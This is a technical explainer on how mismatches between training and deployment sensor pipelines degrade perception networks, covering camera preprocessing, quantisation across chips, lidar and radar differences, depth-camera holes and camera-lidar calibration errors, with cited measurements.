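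The order of the colour channels can also cause errors. OpenCV returns blue, green and red, whereas TensorFlow and PyTorch, two common frameworks for building networks, use red, green and blue. Unless the software swaps them, a red tail light reaches the network as a blue one. In *MLModelScope*, Dakkak, Li and colleagues (2020) found that the wrong order lowered the accuracy of six well-known image classifiers by 11 to 14 percentage points, and that leaving out the usual cropping lowered it by 0.1 to 2 points. Li and colleagues had also warned that the order of type conversion and normalisation matters, and showed visible differences in a sample image. But the change of type conversion that Dakkak and colleagues tried affected accuracy by at most 0.02 points over the whole test set.

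The engineers who write the on-board code often do not know what the training code did. *ML-EXRAY* (Qiu, Vavelidou and colleagues, 2021) collects such cases from companies that ship machine-learning products. For instance, the training framework usually converts pixel values internally, so even the model's author may not know about the conversion. Three popular classifiers, MobileNet, VGG and DenseNet, use different conventions for channel order or value range.

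### A scaling error in numbers

Suppose the training code converted each 8-bit level v to v/127.5 − 1, which ranges from −1 to 1, but the on-board code computes v/255, which ranges from 0 to 1. The table shows the effect on four pixels, including pixels from the dark coat and the wall behind it after tone mapping.

| Pixel | 8-bit level | Value the network expects | Value it receives | Level that this value stood for in training |
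|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | −1 | 0 | 127.5 |
| Coat | 89 | −0.30 | 0.35 | 172 |
| Wall | 97 | −0.24 | 0.38 | 176 |
| White | 255 | 1 | 1 | 255 |

The network receives a washed-out picture. Black has become mid-grey, and the coat differs from the wall by 4 levels instead of 8.

No error appears, because the array has the right shape and type. Even a check that all values lie between −1 and 1 would pass. A better check would cover many images and raise an alarm if no value fell below 0.

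The network also continues to work after a fashion, and the arithmetic of its first layer suggests why. A filter there computes a weighted sum of pixel values, Σwᵢxᵢ + b. If every xᵢ arrives as (xᵢ + 1)/2, the filter computes

½Σwᵢxᵢ + ½Σwᵢ + b.

In a filter that detects edges, the weights add up to roughly zero, so the middle term nearly disappears. The filter still responds to the same edges, but at half the strength. Other filters gain a constant offset that was absent in training. Both changes affect the inputs to later layers.

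Qiu and colleagues found that the wrong scaling lowered the accuracy of image classifiers by up to 20 points. For two object detectors, wrong scaling or wrong channel order lowered mAP by up to 4 points. Rotating the image by 90 degrees lowered the classifiers' accuracy by 21 to 39 points, even though most of them had trained on randomly rotated or flipped images. A developer would probably notice the rotation on the first day, but could attribute a 4-point loss to the ordinary difficulty of real streets.

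### Which inconsistencies cost most

*SysNoise* sorts the inconsistencies into three classes by where they occur. Pre-processing covers the decoder, the resizing method and the colour conversion. Model inference covers how the chip's software carries out the network's operations, including the number format. Post-processing turns the network's outputs into final results such as bounding boxes. Wang, Li and colleagues trained more than 20 networks, each with one fixed configuration, and then changed the software around them, using four decoders and eleven resizing methods.

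The table shows the points lost, on a 100-point scale, by three networks built on ResNet-50. The third network assigns a class to every pixel of Cityscapes street scenes and is scored by mean IoU over classes. The figures for decoders and resizing are for the worst alternative.

| Change | Classifier | Detector (Faster R-CNN) | Street segmentation (DeepLabV3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score without changes | 76.39 | 37.36 | 78.05 |
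| Decoder | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Resizing method | 1.69 | 3.15 | 0.04 |
| Conversion to YUV and back | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 8-bit integers | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Rounding of pooling size | 1.24 | 3.14 | 4.02 |
| Upsampling method | – | 1.66 | 3.06 |
| One pixel added to boxes | – | 2.39 | – |
| All combined | 3.95 | 10.67 | 4.51 |

Some of the most harmful changes occur inside the network, where few people would look for them. A pooling layer shrinks its input by keeping the largest value in each small window. For an input 112 values wide, with a window of 3, a step of 2 and a border of 1, the output width is calculated as (112 − 3 + 2)/2 + 1 = 56.5. Software for some chips rounds this down to 56 columns, while software for others rounds it up to 57. Upsampling enlarges a coarse map of features so that the network can combine it with a finer one. The choice of interpolation method affects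 the result, as it does when resizing pictures.

Part of the detector's 10.67-point loss from the extra pixel may come from slightly misplaced boxes rather than missed objects. If a perfect box of 20 by 50 pixels grows to 21 by 51, its IoU with the label falls to 0.93. COCO, the benchmark used for the detectors, averages AP over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so this box counts as wrong at the strictest threshold.

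The largest classification loss, 9.97 points, is also not typical of larger networks. It occurred in MCUNet, a tiny network for microcontrollers, where the worst resizing method alone caused a loss of 9.31 points. Within a family of networks, the larger ones usually lose less. EfficientNet-B4, the largest of its family in the test, lost 2.32 points with all changes combined. All of these networks date from 2021 or earlier. Current large networks may be more robust, but a vehicle's computer often has room only for a small one.

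The combined loss from several changes can differ from the sum of their separate losses. The worst single losses of the Faster R-CNN detector in the table sum to 10.56 points, close to the measured combined loss of 10.67. For RetinaNet, another detector built on ResNet-50, they sum to 10.00, but the measured combined loss was 8.93. In the classifier, 8-bit integers caused a loss of 0.06 points on their own and 1.09 points on top of the other changes. A team that tests each change separately could therefore dismiss one that matters in combination.

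*Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026) confirms that resizing can still cause large errors. It examines a network trained on hospital ultrasound images and used with a cheap handheld probe. Squeezing the images directly into the network's input shape gave a mean error of 49.45 mm. Padding them with bars to preserve their proportions reduced it to 16.59 mm, with the same images and weights. Most of the apparent device gap was therefore due to a software mistake, though a large gap remained after the correction. Driving images carry the same risk. If software squeezes a 1,920 by 1,280 pixel image into a square, every pedestrian becomes 1.5 times as tall relative to their width.

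Wang, Li and colleagues also tried general remedies, with little success. None of the data augmentation methods they tested helped against all five kinds of change, and several increased the losses from resizing and number format. Adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to fool it, increased the loss for 80% of the kinds of change. TENT, which adjusts a network during operation to make its predictions more confident, raised ResNet-50's average loss under a changed decoder from 0.98 to 4.81 points.

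Wang, Li and colleagues found that a more specific remedy, picking the resizing method at random during training, worked better. A ResNet-50 trained only with Pillow's bilinear method scored 76.57% with that method, but 72.09% with the worst of six. After mixed training, it scored 76.15% with Pillow's bilinear method and at least 75.79% with all six. Mixing decoders had a similar effect. Mixed training is meant to expose the network to every method in advance, so a manufacturer cannot use these results to predict how well the network would perform with an unfamiliar method.

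### Replaying data through a reference pipeline

Qiu and colleagues built ML-EXRAY to find such errors without guesswork. The developer adds a few lines to the on-board program so that it records its inputs, its outputs and any intermediate arrays of interest. A reference pipeline, adapted from the original training code, then processes the same data on a workstation. If the accuracy on the device is lower, the tool compares the two runs layer by layer. For each layer, it computes

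root-mean-square difference / (largest output − smallest output),

and looks for the first sudden jump. A jump at the network's input indicates a fault in the preparation of the data, while a jump further in indicates a faulty operation.

Short test programs called assertions then check for particular causes. For example, one assertion compares the two input arrays and, if they differ, swaps red and blue in one of them and compares again. If the arrays now match, the difference came from the channel order.

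In tests on two Pixel phones, this method uncovered two previously unknown faults in TensorFlow Lite, Google's software for running networks on small devices. An 8-bit version of MobileNetV2 had an accuracy of 0%, and the differences jumped at the second layer, a depthwise convolution, which filters each channel separately. When Qiu and colleagues replaced the fast code with slow reference code, the network worked again. MobileNetV3 stayed at 0% even with the reference code, and the differences jumped at its average-pooling layers. The reference code took about 21.7 seconds per image instead of 0.1, so it was only practical for debugging.

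Correcting the bugs in the study recovered up to 30 points of accuracy. Basic recording added no more than 3 milliseconds per frame. Recording every layer took from 14 seconds to more than 100, so developers would do that offline.

The method works only if the reference is correct, and an engineer who misunderstands the scaling may build the same mistake into both pipelines. Replay also compares two versions of p on the same stored readings, so it cannot detect differences between the readings of the production camera and those of the camera used for training.

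### When chips round differently

Training normally uses 32-bit floating-point numbers. Halving them to 16 bits cost the classifiers in *SysNoise* at most 0.05 points. Many on-board chips work with 8-bit integers, because these save memory and can be faster. The conversion, called quantisation, replaces each value x by

q = clip(round(x/s) + z),

where s is a scale, z is the integer that stands for zero, and clip keeps the result within the 256 available levels. The network later uses s(q − z) as an approximation of x.

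Engineers choose the scale s by running the network on a set of calibration images. Suppose one layer's values range from 0 to 6 on these images, so that s = 6/255, or about 0.024, with zero point z = 0 and levels from 0 to 255. The values 0.50 and 0.55 then become 21 and 23. If one unusual image produces a value of 60, s rises to 0.24 and both become 2. If the calibration set contains only daytime images and headlights at night produce a value of 9, the chip clips it to 6. Calibration images are thus another kind of development data, and they should come through the production camera and software.

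Even with fixed scales, the same model can produce different predictions on two chips. Shin (2026), in *Is INT8 Portable?*, ran the same ResNet-50 file on several processors, including those in a Raspberry Pi, a desktop computer and a Jetson board, and compared the predicted classes for 1,000 images. With 32-bit numbers, every measured pair of processors agreed on all 1,000 images. With 8-bit integers, pairs agreed on all 1,000 only if they used the same low-level integer code; otherwise they agreed on 958 to 965.

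The cause is the rounding at the end of each layer. The chip adds up integer products exactly, then multiplies the sum by a scale and rounds it. If the scaled sum is 12.5, one program may round it to 12 and another to 13, and the following layers then compute with different inputs.

Average accuracy hardly changed, because gains and losses cancelled out. The pattern resembles the instability that Cidon and colleagues found between phones, but here the input pictures were identical. At most 4.2% of the images received different labels, so the instability was no higher than that.

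Chips designed for neural networks (NPUs) caused more trouble. A Qualcomm chip ignored the scales in the file, and accuracy fell from 0.75 to 0.005, although the program compiled and ran without an error. The compiler for a DEEPX chip rejected the file. Both chips worked once Shin used each vendor's own quantisation tool, but the manufacturer then no longer controls the scales. Shin tested only one unit of each device, so the results show that these failures occur but don't establish how common they are.

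The perfect agreement for 32-bit numbers does not hold everywhere. Wen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, generated 100,000 artificial networks from parts of real ones and ran them on five data-centre and desktop processors. Outputs matched those of an Nvidia chip in 99.8% of cases on AMD, 99.6% on Intel, 95% on Huawei and 86% on a Mac. They compared the output numbers within a narrow tolerance, a much stricter test than Shin's, which compared only the top class. Random inputs and artificial networks probably also trigger faults that a normal vision network would avoid. But some of the causes were errors in the vendors' code, and a company cannot assume that using floating-point numbers will prevent such errors.

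### What engineers can remove

Errors in scaling, channel order, orientation and cropping come from ordinary code, and engineers can eliminate them. They can start by listing the preparation steps in order, as Dakkak and colleagues do in a text file that includes cropping to the central 87.5%, resizing to 299 by 299 pixels and subtracting 127.5. Such a file also needs to name the exact library and version. In *SysNoise*, a network trained with Pillow's bilinear resizing lost 1.2 points with OpenCV's bilinear resizing.

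Sharing the input-preparation code between training and on-board software is safer than rewriting it from a description. Some developers build the preparation steps into the network file itself, which, as Qiu and colleagues note, leaves fewer opportunities for bugs. If the training and on-board code give bit-exact results, a replay test can require the two input arrays to be identical. This test is much more sensitive than comparing accuracy, because a single wrong pixel makes it fail.

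*Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models* (Muthu, 2026) recommends similar comparisons for industrial cameras and mobile robots, and advises teams to fix the preparation steps before tuning any decision thresholds. The paper draws on an engineer's experience and reports no new measurements. Its most useful addition concerns the board support package (the drivers and system software that connect a computer board to its operating system). An update to this layer can change colour conversion or add a hidden resize, so it calls for a new replay test even if the application is unchanged.

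Hardware decoders are harder to deal with. A manufacturer can give up their speed and run the training library on the vehicle, or pass the training images through the vehicle's decoder and resizing code. The second option keeps the speed but ties the training data to one type of chip. Mixed training is a reasonable fallback for a fleet with several types.

Integer arithmetic will differ between chips as long as vendors keep their own rounding rules and closed compilers. In *Quant-Trim in Practice*, Dhahri and Urban (2025) prepare a network for these differences by simulating 8-bit rounding and limiting extreme weights during training. They report smaller accuracy losses across chips, but the outputs may still differ. Shin cites an experiment with language models in which restricting scales to powers of two made two versions of the integer code agree exactly, but a closed compiler may not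 let a manufacturer choose such scales.

A manufacturer therefore has to test the converted network on the chip that will run it. In *Benchmarking Vendor-Guided Optimizations on Edge NPUs* (2026), following the vendors' conversion advice improved both accuracy and speed in 10 of 12 combinations of chip and task, with the original network and data preparation held constant. A score from the training computer could thus be too low as well as too high.

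When a vehicle has two different computers that check each other, and both run the same 8-bit network with different integer code, they may disagree on about 4% of images even when neither is broken. The comparison must allow for these disagreements and still detect real faults.

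## Lidar, radar and depth cameras

Two cameras with the same resolution produce the same number of pixels, and only the pixel values differ. Switching to a different lidar or radar also changes the number of measurements and where they lie. A depth camera has a fixed pixel grid like an ordinary camera, but leaves some pixels empty. Networks trained on data from these sensors learn from where measurements are present or missing, as well as from the measured values.

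### How a lidar builds a point cloud

A spinning lidar contains a column of lasers, or beams, each with its own fixed vertical angle. The column typically turns ten times per second and fires at small horizontal steps. For each echo, the travel time gives the distance r, the laser that fired gives the vertical angle θ, and the rotation of the column gives the horizontal angle φ. The position of the point is then

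x = r cos θ cos φ, y = r cos θ sin φ, z = r sin θ.

On a flat road, the points from each downward beam form a ring around the vehicle.

Solid-state lidars have no spinning column. Many steer the laser with a small moving mirror and cover only a limited field of view. The points follow the mirror's path, so their pattern differs from the rings of a spinning lidar even at the same density. One such sensor, the Blickfeld Cube, scans 52 lines in a field of view 70° wide and 30° high. It is one of three lidars in the simulated data that *S2S-Net* (Teufel, Gamerdinger and Bringmann, 2025) uses.

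A lidar point's intensity, or echo strength, depends on the surface, the angle at which the laser hits it and the distance. For a surface larger than the laser spot, the echo weakens with the square of the distance, so a dark coat at 20 metres returns about four times as much light as the same coat at 40 metres. Some lidars report this raw strength, while others correct it for distance and give the coat a similar value at both ranges. A network trained on corrected values may make errors on raw ones, even though both are called intensity.

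The lidar takes 0.1 seconds to rotate once, during which a car at 50 km/h moves 1.4 metres. The lidar therefore measures the first and last points of a sweep from different places. Software usually corrects for this by using the car's speed and rate of turn to move the points to where they would appear from a single position. If the training data had this correction and the on-board data do not, the two sets of point clouds differ in shape.

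The correction does not account for the movement of other road users, but this usually matters less. A 4.5-metre car seen from the side at 20 metres takes up about 13° of the lidar's rotation. The laser crosses it in 3.6 milliseconds, during which a car at 50 km/h moves 5 centimetres. *MR-LiDAR* (Cui, Cao and colleagues, 2026) checked for such stretching with a fixed roadside lidar. The points on a passing car covered 87.5% of its length at 10 km/h and 88.3% at 50 km/h.

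Software often sorts the points into a grid of small boxes called voxels and describes each voxel by the average of its points. The grid in S2S-Net covers 280 by 80 by 4 metres and has 358 million voxels, each measuring 5 by 5 by 10 centimetres. Almost all are empty, so the software stores only the occupied ones. Other systems project the points onto an image with one row per beam and one column per horizontal step, so changing from 64 beams to 32 halves the height of the image.

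### What beam spacing does to a pedestrian

A pedestrian 1.7 metres tall and 40 metres away spans arctan(1.7/40), or about 2.4°, vertically. The table compares two lidars, one with beams 0.43° apart and the other 1.33°. Its figures are for a pedestrian half a metre wide, lidars that both fire every 0.2° horizontally, and voxels 20 centimetres high.

| | 0.43° spacing | 1.33° spacing |
|---|---|---|
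| Vertical gap between beams at 40 m | 0.30 m | 0.93 m |
| Beams that hit the pedestrian | 5 or 6 | 1 or 2 |
| Points on the pedestrian | 15 to 24 | 3 to 8 |
| Occupied layers of voxels, out of about 9 | 5 or 6 | 1 or 2 |

The first layer of a voxel network typically processes blocks of 3 by 3 by 3 voxels, and each block here is 60 centimetres tall. With the finer lidar, a block on the pedestrian's body usually contains two hits, one above the other. With the coarser lidar, it contains at most one. A filter that learned to respond to two stacked hits would therefore not respond to this pedestrian. Later layers combine larger areas and may make up for some of this, but their inputs have also changed.

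A pedestrian would have to be about 13 metres from the coarser lidar to be hit by as many beams as from the finer one at 40 metres. At 13 metres, each beam would leave about 11 points across the body instead of three or four. Changing the lidar therefore alters the proportions of the pattern the network receives, so the effect is not equivalent to a shift in distance.

### The same drive through two lidars

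Measuring how a change of lidar affects a detector requires recordings of the same scenes with both sensors. Richter, Faion and colleagues at Bosch made such recordings for *Understanding the Domain Gap in LiDAR Object Detection Networks* (2022). They mounted 64-beam Hesai Pandar64P and 32-beam Velodyne VLP-32C lidars in alternating positions on the roof of one car. The car drove 7,800 km through six European countries, and the study used about 13,100 frames with 432,000 labelled boxes.

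Richter and colleagues trained the PIXOR detector separately on data from each type of lidar, using the same starting weights, and tested both versions on data from both types. They define the inference gap as the difference between one trained network's scores on data from the two lidars. The training gap is the difference between the scores of two networks, trained on different lidars, when both are tested on data from the same lidar.

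The published AP values are all relative. The table sets the worst combination to 100 and calculates the others from the published percentages. The numbers in brackets show the average number of points per object at which the network found half of such objects.

| | Tested on 64 beams | Tested on 32 beams |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on 64 beams | 125 (62 points) | 100 (98 points) |
| Trained on 32 beams | 117 (72 points) | 106 (70 points) |

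The inference gap is the difference between scores along each row. Whichever lidar supplied the training data, the network scored higher when tested on the 64-beam lidar, by 25% for one network and 11% for the other. This gap was largest in the areas around the car where the 64-beam lidars placed more points on each object. Comparing scores down each column shows the training gap. Training on the lidar used in the test raised the score by 7% for 64 beams and 6% for 32, and this advantage was spread evenly around the car.

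Either gap can mask the other. If a manufacturer replaces the 32-beam lidar with the 64-beam one and keeps the old network, the score rises from 106 to 117, which looks like a success, but a retrained network would reach 125. If the manufacturer instead replaces the 64-beam lidar with the cheaper 32-beam one, the score falls from 125 to 100, and retraining raises it only to 106, because most of the loss comes from points that the cheaper lidar does not measure.

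The counts in brackets show that the number of points is only part of the explanation. The network trained on 64 beams needed 98 points per object on the coarser lidar but only 62 on the 64-beam lidar. Knowing how many points fall on a pedestrian at 40 metres is therefore not enough to predict whether the network will detect the pedestrian.

These results come from one detector with a 2018 architecture, and newer detectors may show larger or smaller gaps. The two lidars came from different manufacturers, so the training gap may reflect differences in noise or range accuracy as well as in beam count. Recording every scene with both sensors is still a good way to test a sensor change.

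### Why 80 beams matched 128

The number of beams on a lidar's data sheet can be a misleading guide to how many points it places on an object. Cui and colleagues compared lidars with 16, 32, 80 and 128 beams by mounting each in turn on the same roadside bracket, 1.5 metres high. A car, an SUV, an e-bike and a bicycle passed one at a time at 10 km/h. The 80-beam and 128-beam lidars placed almost the same number of points on each target.

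The measured beam angles explain this result. Both lidars have 77 beams pointing below the horizon, and the angles of these beams differ by at most 0.07° between the two lidars. The larger model's 48 extra beams all point above the horizon, where they mostly miss road users.

Cui and colleagues therefore propose the effective beam count, the number of beams whose vertical angles fall within the angle that a target spans. For a car at 20, 40 and 80 metres, the 80-beam lidar had 43, 21 and 10 effective beams. If its beams were evenly spaced over the same vertical range, the counts would be 14, 7 and 4. One 80-beam lidar can thus sample a car three times as densely as another. The count also depends on mounting height. For a car 7.5 metres away, raising the 80-beam lidar from 1.5 to 2.5 metres reduced the count from 72 to 7.

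To see how this affects detection, Cui and colleagues trained two detectors, CenterPoint and SECOND, separately for each lidar. They then fitted a statistical model relating the effective beam count to the average IoU of the boxes predicted near a target. Each additional effective beam was associated with an IoU gain of 0.177 percentage points for CenterPoint and 0.280 for SECOND. For a car within 20 metres, the effective count was 4.5 with the 16-beam lidar and 67.5 with the 80-beam one. For this difference of 63 beams, the model predicts an IoU 11.2 points higher with the 80-beam lidar for CenterPoint and 17.6 points higher for SECOND.

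The measured differences for this case were 15.1 and 16.6 points, so the straight-line model is only a rough guide. It describes how well the boxes fit and is little help in predicting missed objects, because the effective count had no significant relation to recall. Recall was close to 100% for many targets, partly because the test left out frames with fewer than 40 points on the target. With the 16-beam lidar, however, CenterPoint found only 17% of cars between 20 and 40 metres away, and SECOND found under 5%.

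The 80-beam and 128-beam lidars also matched more closely in point counts than in detection scores. Beyond 20 metres, CenterPoint's IoU for cars was 4 to 6 points lower with the 80-beam lidar than with the 128-beam one. Cui and colleagues call the results broadly comparable, which is mostly true for SUVs and e-bikes.

Each lidar had its own trained detector, so these differences reflect what the sensors captured, not the mismatch that arises when a detector receives data from an unfamiliar sensor. Comparing beam angles is still a useful first check for a manufacturer planning to change lidars. If the old and new sensors' angles agree over the part of the scene where road users appear, one important cause of mismatch is small, even if the sensors have different numbers of beams.

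### Vehicles that share their point clouds

In collective perception, vehicles send each other sensor data by radio so that each can detect objects hidden from its own view. Developers know in advance which lidar their own vehicle uses, but the data from other vehicles may come from lidars that the receiving network has never trained on.

S2S-Net reduces the difference between lidars by sending only the coordinates of occupied voxels, without intensity or the number of points per voxel, which vary between lidars. The network processes the shared voxels and the receiving vehicle's own points in separate branches and merges them at several stages. Where both branches have data for a voxel, it keeps the larger of the two values for each feature.

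Teufel and colleagues tested the network in simulation with the 64-beam Velodyne HDL64, the 32-beam VLP32 and the Blickfeld Cube. All vehicles had the same lidar during training. In the test, the receiving vehicle kept that lidar and the others had different ones. The table gives AP on a 100-point scale for cars, pedestrians and cyclists, in that order.

| Receiver's own lidar | No sharing | Others use HDL64 | Others use VLP32 | Others use Cube |
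|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDL64 | 34.2 / 20.5 / 20.3 | 50.0 / 32.1 / 26.3 | 52.9 / 30.3 / 30.0 | 46.1 / 30.1 / 23.4 |
| VLP32 | 38.3 / 29.8 / 22.2 | 41.0 / 32.2 / 22.2 | 42.4 / 35.5 / 23.8 | 38.4 / 28.1 / 17.0 |
| Cube | 8.3 / 1.7 / 2.1 | 20.4 / 7.1 / 7.2 | 24.5 / 7.3 / 8.9 | 12.2 / 4.7 / 3.3 |

The scores are low partly because the test also counted objects that no vehicle could see. Sharing helped a receiver with the HDL64 whichever lidar the other vehicles used. Teufel and colleagues conclude that the network works well with unfamiliar sensors and attribute the weaker results with the Cube to its narrow field of view.

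In the VLP32 row, when the other vehicles used the Cube, AP for cyclists was 17.0, compared with 22.2 for a network that used no shared data, and AP for pedestrians was also lower. The Cube's narrow field of view explains why its data would help less, but not on its own why they would make detection worse. The network may have learned to rely on all-round data from other vehicles and then treated the gaps in the Cube's data as empty space. That would be a domain mismatch even though every voxel the network received was correct.

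Teufel and colleagues did not change the receiving vehicle's own lidar in the experiment, because they assume that a manufacturer can always train on data from it. The results therefore do not show how well S2S-Net would perform if that lidar were replaced.

### How radars differ

In their survey of transfer learning, Liu and colleagues name resolution, field of view and noise as the main differences between radars. A row of N antennas half a wavelength apart has an angular resolution of roughly 2/N radians. With eight antennas this is about 14°, so two people 40 metres away must stand about 10 metres apart to appear as separate echoes. With 80 antennas, 1 metre is enough. *Towards Foundational Models for Single-Chip Radar* (2025) notes that single-chip radars have poor angular resolution because they are compact. Larger radars combine several chips to get finer resolution.

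The threshold test that reduces the distance-speed map to points can also differ. Most radars use a constant false alarm rate (CFAR) test, which compares the power in each cell of the map with the average power of its neighbours. In the textbook version with N neighbours, a cell passes if its power exceeds that average by a factor of

α = N(p^(−1/N) − 1),

where p is the accepted chance that noise alone passes the test. With 16 neighbours, α is 8.6 for a chance of 1 in 1,000 and 12.5 for 1 in 10,000. An echo ten times as strong as its surroundings thus becomes a point in a radar with the first setting and disappears in a radar with the second. The surroundings matter too. If a pedestrian stands next to a parked truck, the truck's strong echo raises the average and may hide the person.

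*STAR* (2026) criticises this design because CFAR is meant to suppress false alarms, without regard for what a later network needs. Retraining the network cannot recover an echo that CFAR removed, just as it cannot recover detail lost in an underexposed camera image.

*Dual Radar* (2023) contains driving data from two radars that measure height as well as distance, direction and speed. Their point clouds differ in density and noise, and different detectors did well on each. Such paired recordings are rare. According to the review *4D Radar Perception Algorithms for Autonomous Driving* (2026), no single road data set combines raw measurements, processed point clouds, full labels and varied radar hardware. This makes it hard to tell whether a network has learned something general about radar or has only adapted to one sensor.

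*Bidirectional Modeling of mmWave Human Signals for Enhancement & Synthesis* (2026) used data from three commercial radars sensing people indoors, one at 77 GHz and two at 60 GHz. A moving body shifts the frequency of the radar signal by 2vf/c, where v is the body's speed towards the radar, f the radar's frequency and c the speed of light. A person walking towards the radar at 1.5 m/s produces a shift of 770 Hz at 77 GHz and 600 Hz at 60 GHz. On data from a new radar, the error of a comparison model rose by 23 to 24%. The error of a model that works with normalised frequency shifts rose by about 16% on one of the new data sets. Antennas and rooms changed along with the radar, so these increases cannot be attributed to the sensor alone.

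Losses measured on the road are larger but even harder to attribute. In *Understanding Cross-Sensor Feature Variations for Generalizable 3D Perception*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained radar-camera detectors on one data set and tested them on another. One detector, BEVFusion, reached an mAP of 22.0 on the Chinese data set TJ4DRadSet after training on the Dutch data set View-of-Delft, compared with 35.5 after training on TJ4DRadSet itself. For pedestrians, AP was 14.4 instead of 25.5. When Qiu and colleagues varied the camera images during training but not the radar data, mAP rose to 27.4. Much of the gap may therefore have little to do with the radar.

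*CLRNet* (2026) reports a much larger effect for a network that estimates the position of a radar relative to a camera. The network's median error on Dual Radar was 1.8 centimetres after training on the same data set and 139 centimetres after training on View-of-Delft. Here, too, the data sets differ in camera and mounting as well as radar.

### Depth cameras on robots

Many robots measure nearby objects with a depth camera, which supplies a distance for each pixel. A stereo depth camera takes two pictures from slightly different positions and looks for the same detail in both. If the detail is shifted by d pixels, its distance is

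Z = fb/d,

where f is the focal length in pixels and b is the distance between the two lenses. A small matching error Δd changes Z by about Z²Δd/(fb), so the error grows fourfold when the distance doubles.

A depth camera that relies on matching image points finds no match on a blank wall, so it leaves a hole in the depth image. On shiny or transparent surfaces, it may find a false match. At the edge of an object, it may mix the distances of foreground and background and report a surface between them that does not exist. Robot developers often train on depth images from simulators, which compute the exact distance for every pixel, because real recordings are expensive.

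*Parkour in the Wild* (2025), a study of a walking robot, describes full simulation of stereo matching as impractical. Its training software instead adds edge errors to the rendered images, along with patches of missing data that persist from frame to frame. It also blurs the images and limits their range to 2 metres, and the robot does the same to its real images.

In *DiffuDepGrasp* (2025), Zhou, Cui and colleagues tested how a robot arm performs when its training leaves out the errors of real depth cameras. They trained the arm in simulation to grasp objects using only depth images and its joint angles. A policy (the network that chooses the robot's movements) trained on exact depth succeeded in 91.3% of simulated attempts. On the real arm, with raw images from an Intel RealSense D455, it failed every attempt on all 12 objects. Adding random noise during training did not help. Filling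 the holes in the real images raised the success rate to 46.5%, and training with error patterns learned from the real camera raised it to 95.7%. This last policy was also trained in simulation, so differences between simulated and real physics cannot explain the complete failure of the first.

In *Why Does Sensor Depth Fail Learned Manipulation Policies?*, Rasool, Pack and Ahmed (2026) treated noise separately from holes, which are pixels with no depth reading. They measured both on a RealSense D405 attached to a robot's wrist and reproduced them in a simulator. At the simulated working distance of about 14 centimetres, the camera's noise was 0.19 millimetres, but 16.4% of the pixels were holes. A second camera farther away had 15 times the noise but 2.1% holes.

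The table shows the percentage of attempts in which the simulated robot picked up a cube, averaged over eight training runs. The policies received colour images and depth, processed by one of three image networks. "Complete" depth includes the measured noise but has no holes.

| Depth in training / in use | ResNet-18 | DINOv2 | MoGe-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None / none | 47.9 | 76.2 | 69.0 |
| Complete / complete | 57.8 | 86.1 | 79.0 |
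| With holes / with holes | 46.6 | 78.0 | 69.3 |
| Complete / with holes | 43.8 | 62.0 | 41.9 |

Rasool and colleagues found that complete depth images, with no holes where values are missing, raised success by about 10 points. Most of this gain remained when they multiplied the noise by 20, but holes at the camera's normal rate eliminated it. Policies trained on images with holes had largely learned to ignore depth, and they did not improve when given complete images.

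The last row shows a robot trained on clean data and then fitted with a real camera. With MoGe-2, it scored 27 points lower than a robot with no depth camera. With ResNet-18, the loss was too small to distinguish from chance. Holes in just 0.5% of the pixels lowered these policies' scores by 4 to 10 points compared with complete depth. A stronger network offers no protection here, because MoGe-2, which had gained the most from the geometry of the scene, also lost the most when part of it was missing.

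Each policy also received a mask, a second array that marks which pixels are valid. Filling the holes with the nearest measured distance did not help while the mask still marked them as missing. When Rasool and colleagues filled the holes and marked every pixel as valid in both training and use, the gain from depth returned to between 7 and 11 points. The simulated holes were square blocks in random places, whereas real holes cluster on particular surfaces. If the object to be grasped is shiny, filling may give its pixels the distance of the table behind it.

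## Sensor position, calibration and timing

A lidar may correctly measure that a pedestrian is 30 metres away in a certain direction. To use this measurement, the vehicle's software needs the lidar's position and orientation, which come from calibration, and the time of the measurement, which comes from a time stamp. An error in the calibration or the time stamp can misplace everything the lidar detects.

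### Coordinate frames and the two kinds of calibration

Each sensor measures positions in its own coordinate frame, a set of axes that starts at the sensor. Extrinsic calibration, the measured position and orientation of a sensor, lets software convert points from one frame to another. A point X_lidar in the lidar's frame has the position

X_cam = R·X_lidar + T

in the camera's frame. The matrix R rotates the lidar's axes to match the camera's, and the vector T accounts for the distance between the two sensors.

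Intrinsic calibration describes the camera's optics. Its main values are the focal length f, in pixels, and the principal point (u₀, v₀), where the lens's axis meets the image. A point X metres to the right of this axis, Y metres below it and Z metres ahead appears at

u = u₀ + fX/Z, v = v₀ + fY/Z.

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a pedestrian 30 metres ahead of the camera and 3 metres to the right appears 100 pixels to the right of the principal point. *Cal or No Cal?* (2025) produces miscalibrated data by adding small errors to the rotation and translation between the lidar and the camera before projecting lidar points into the image.

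*Auditing Targetless Camera-LiDAR Extrinsic Correction before Recursive Use* (2026) notes that every system fusing camera and lidar data in this way assumes its extrinsic calibration is correct. But heat, vibration and stress on the mounts can shift the sensors. *MambaFusion* (2026) treats a drift of 0.5° as realistic for vehicles in use.

Calibration itself also leaves some error. *Generalizable Target-Less Joint Intrinsic-Extrinsic Camera-LiDAR Calibration using Deep Pixel-Point Correspondences* (2026) reports errors of 2.86 centimetres and 0.13° on a camera that was not in the method's training data. *Can a Display Be Used for Rapid LiDAR-Camera Extrinsic Calibration?* (2026) compared four methods on three real devices, and the lowest mean rotation errors were 0.29°, 1.21° and 2.78°. Each of these figures combines the errors of two calibrations, because the comparison runs from one camera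 through the lidar to a second camera. An error of 1° is therefore plausible, although careful calibration can make it much smaller.

### One degree of heading

If a sensor's assumed heading is wrong by 1°, an object 50 metres ahead appears 0.87 metres (50 × tan 1°) to the side of its true position. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres of space on each side, so this error is enough to make a car in the next lane appear to touch the lane marking.

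When software projects lidar points into a camera image with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a one-degree rotation error can shift the points sideways by about 17 pixels at any distance. A pedestrian half a metre wide covers 50 pixels at 10 metres but only 10 pixels at 50 metres, so at 50 metres all of the pedestrian's lidar points land on the background. A position error of 10 centimetres, by contrast, shifts the points by 10 pixels at 10 metres and by 2 pixels at 50 metres. Rotation errors therefore matter most for distant objects, and position errors for near ones.

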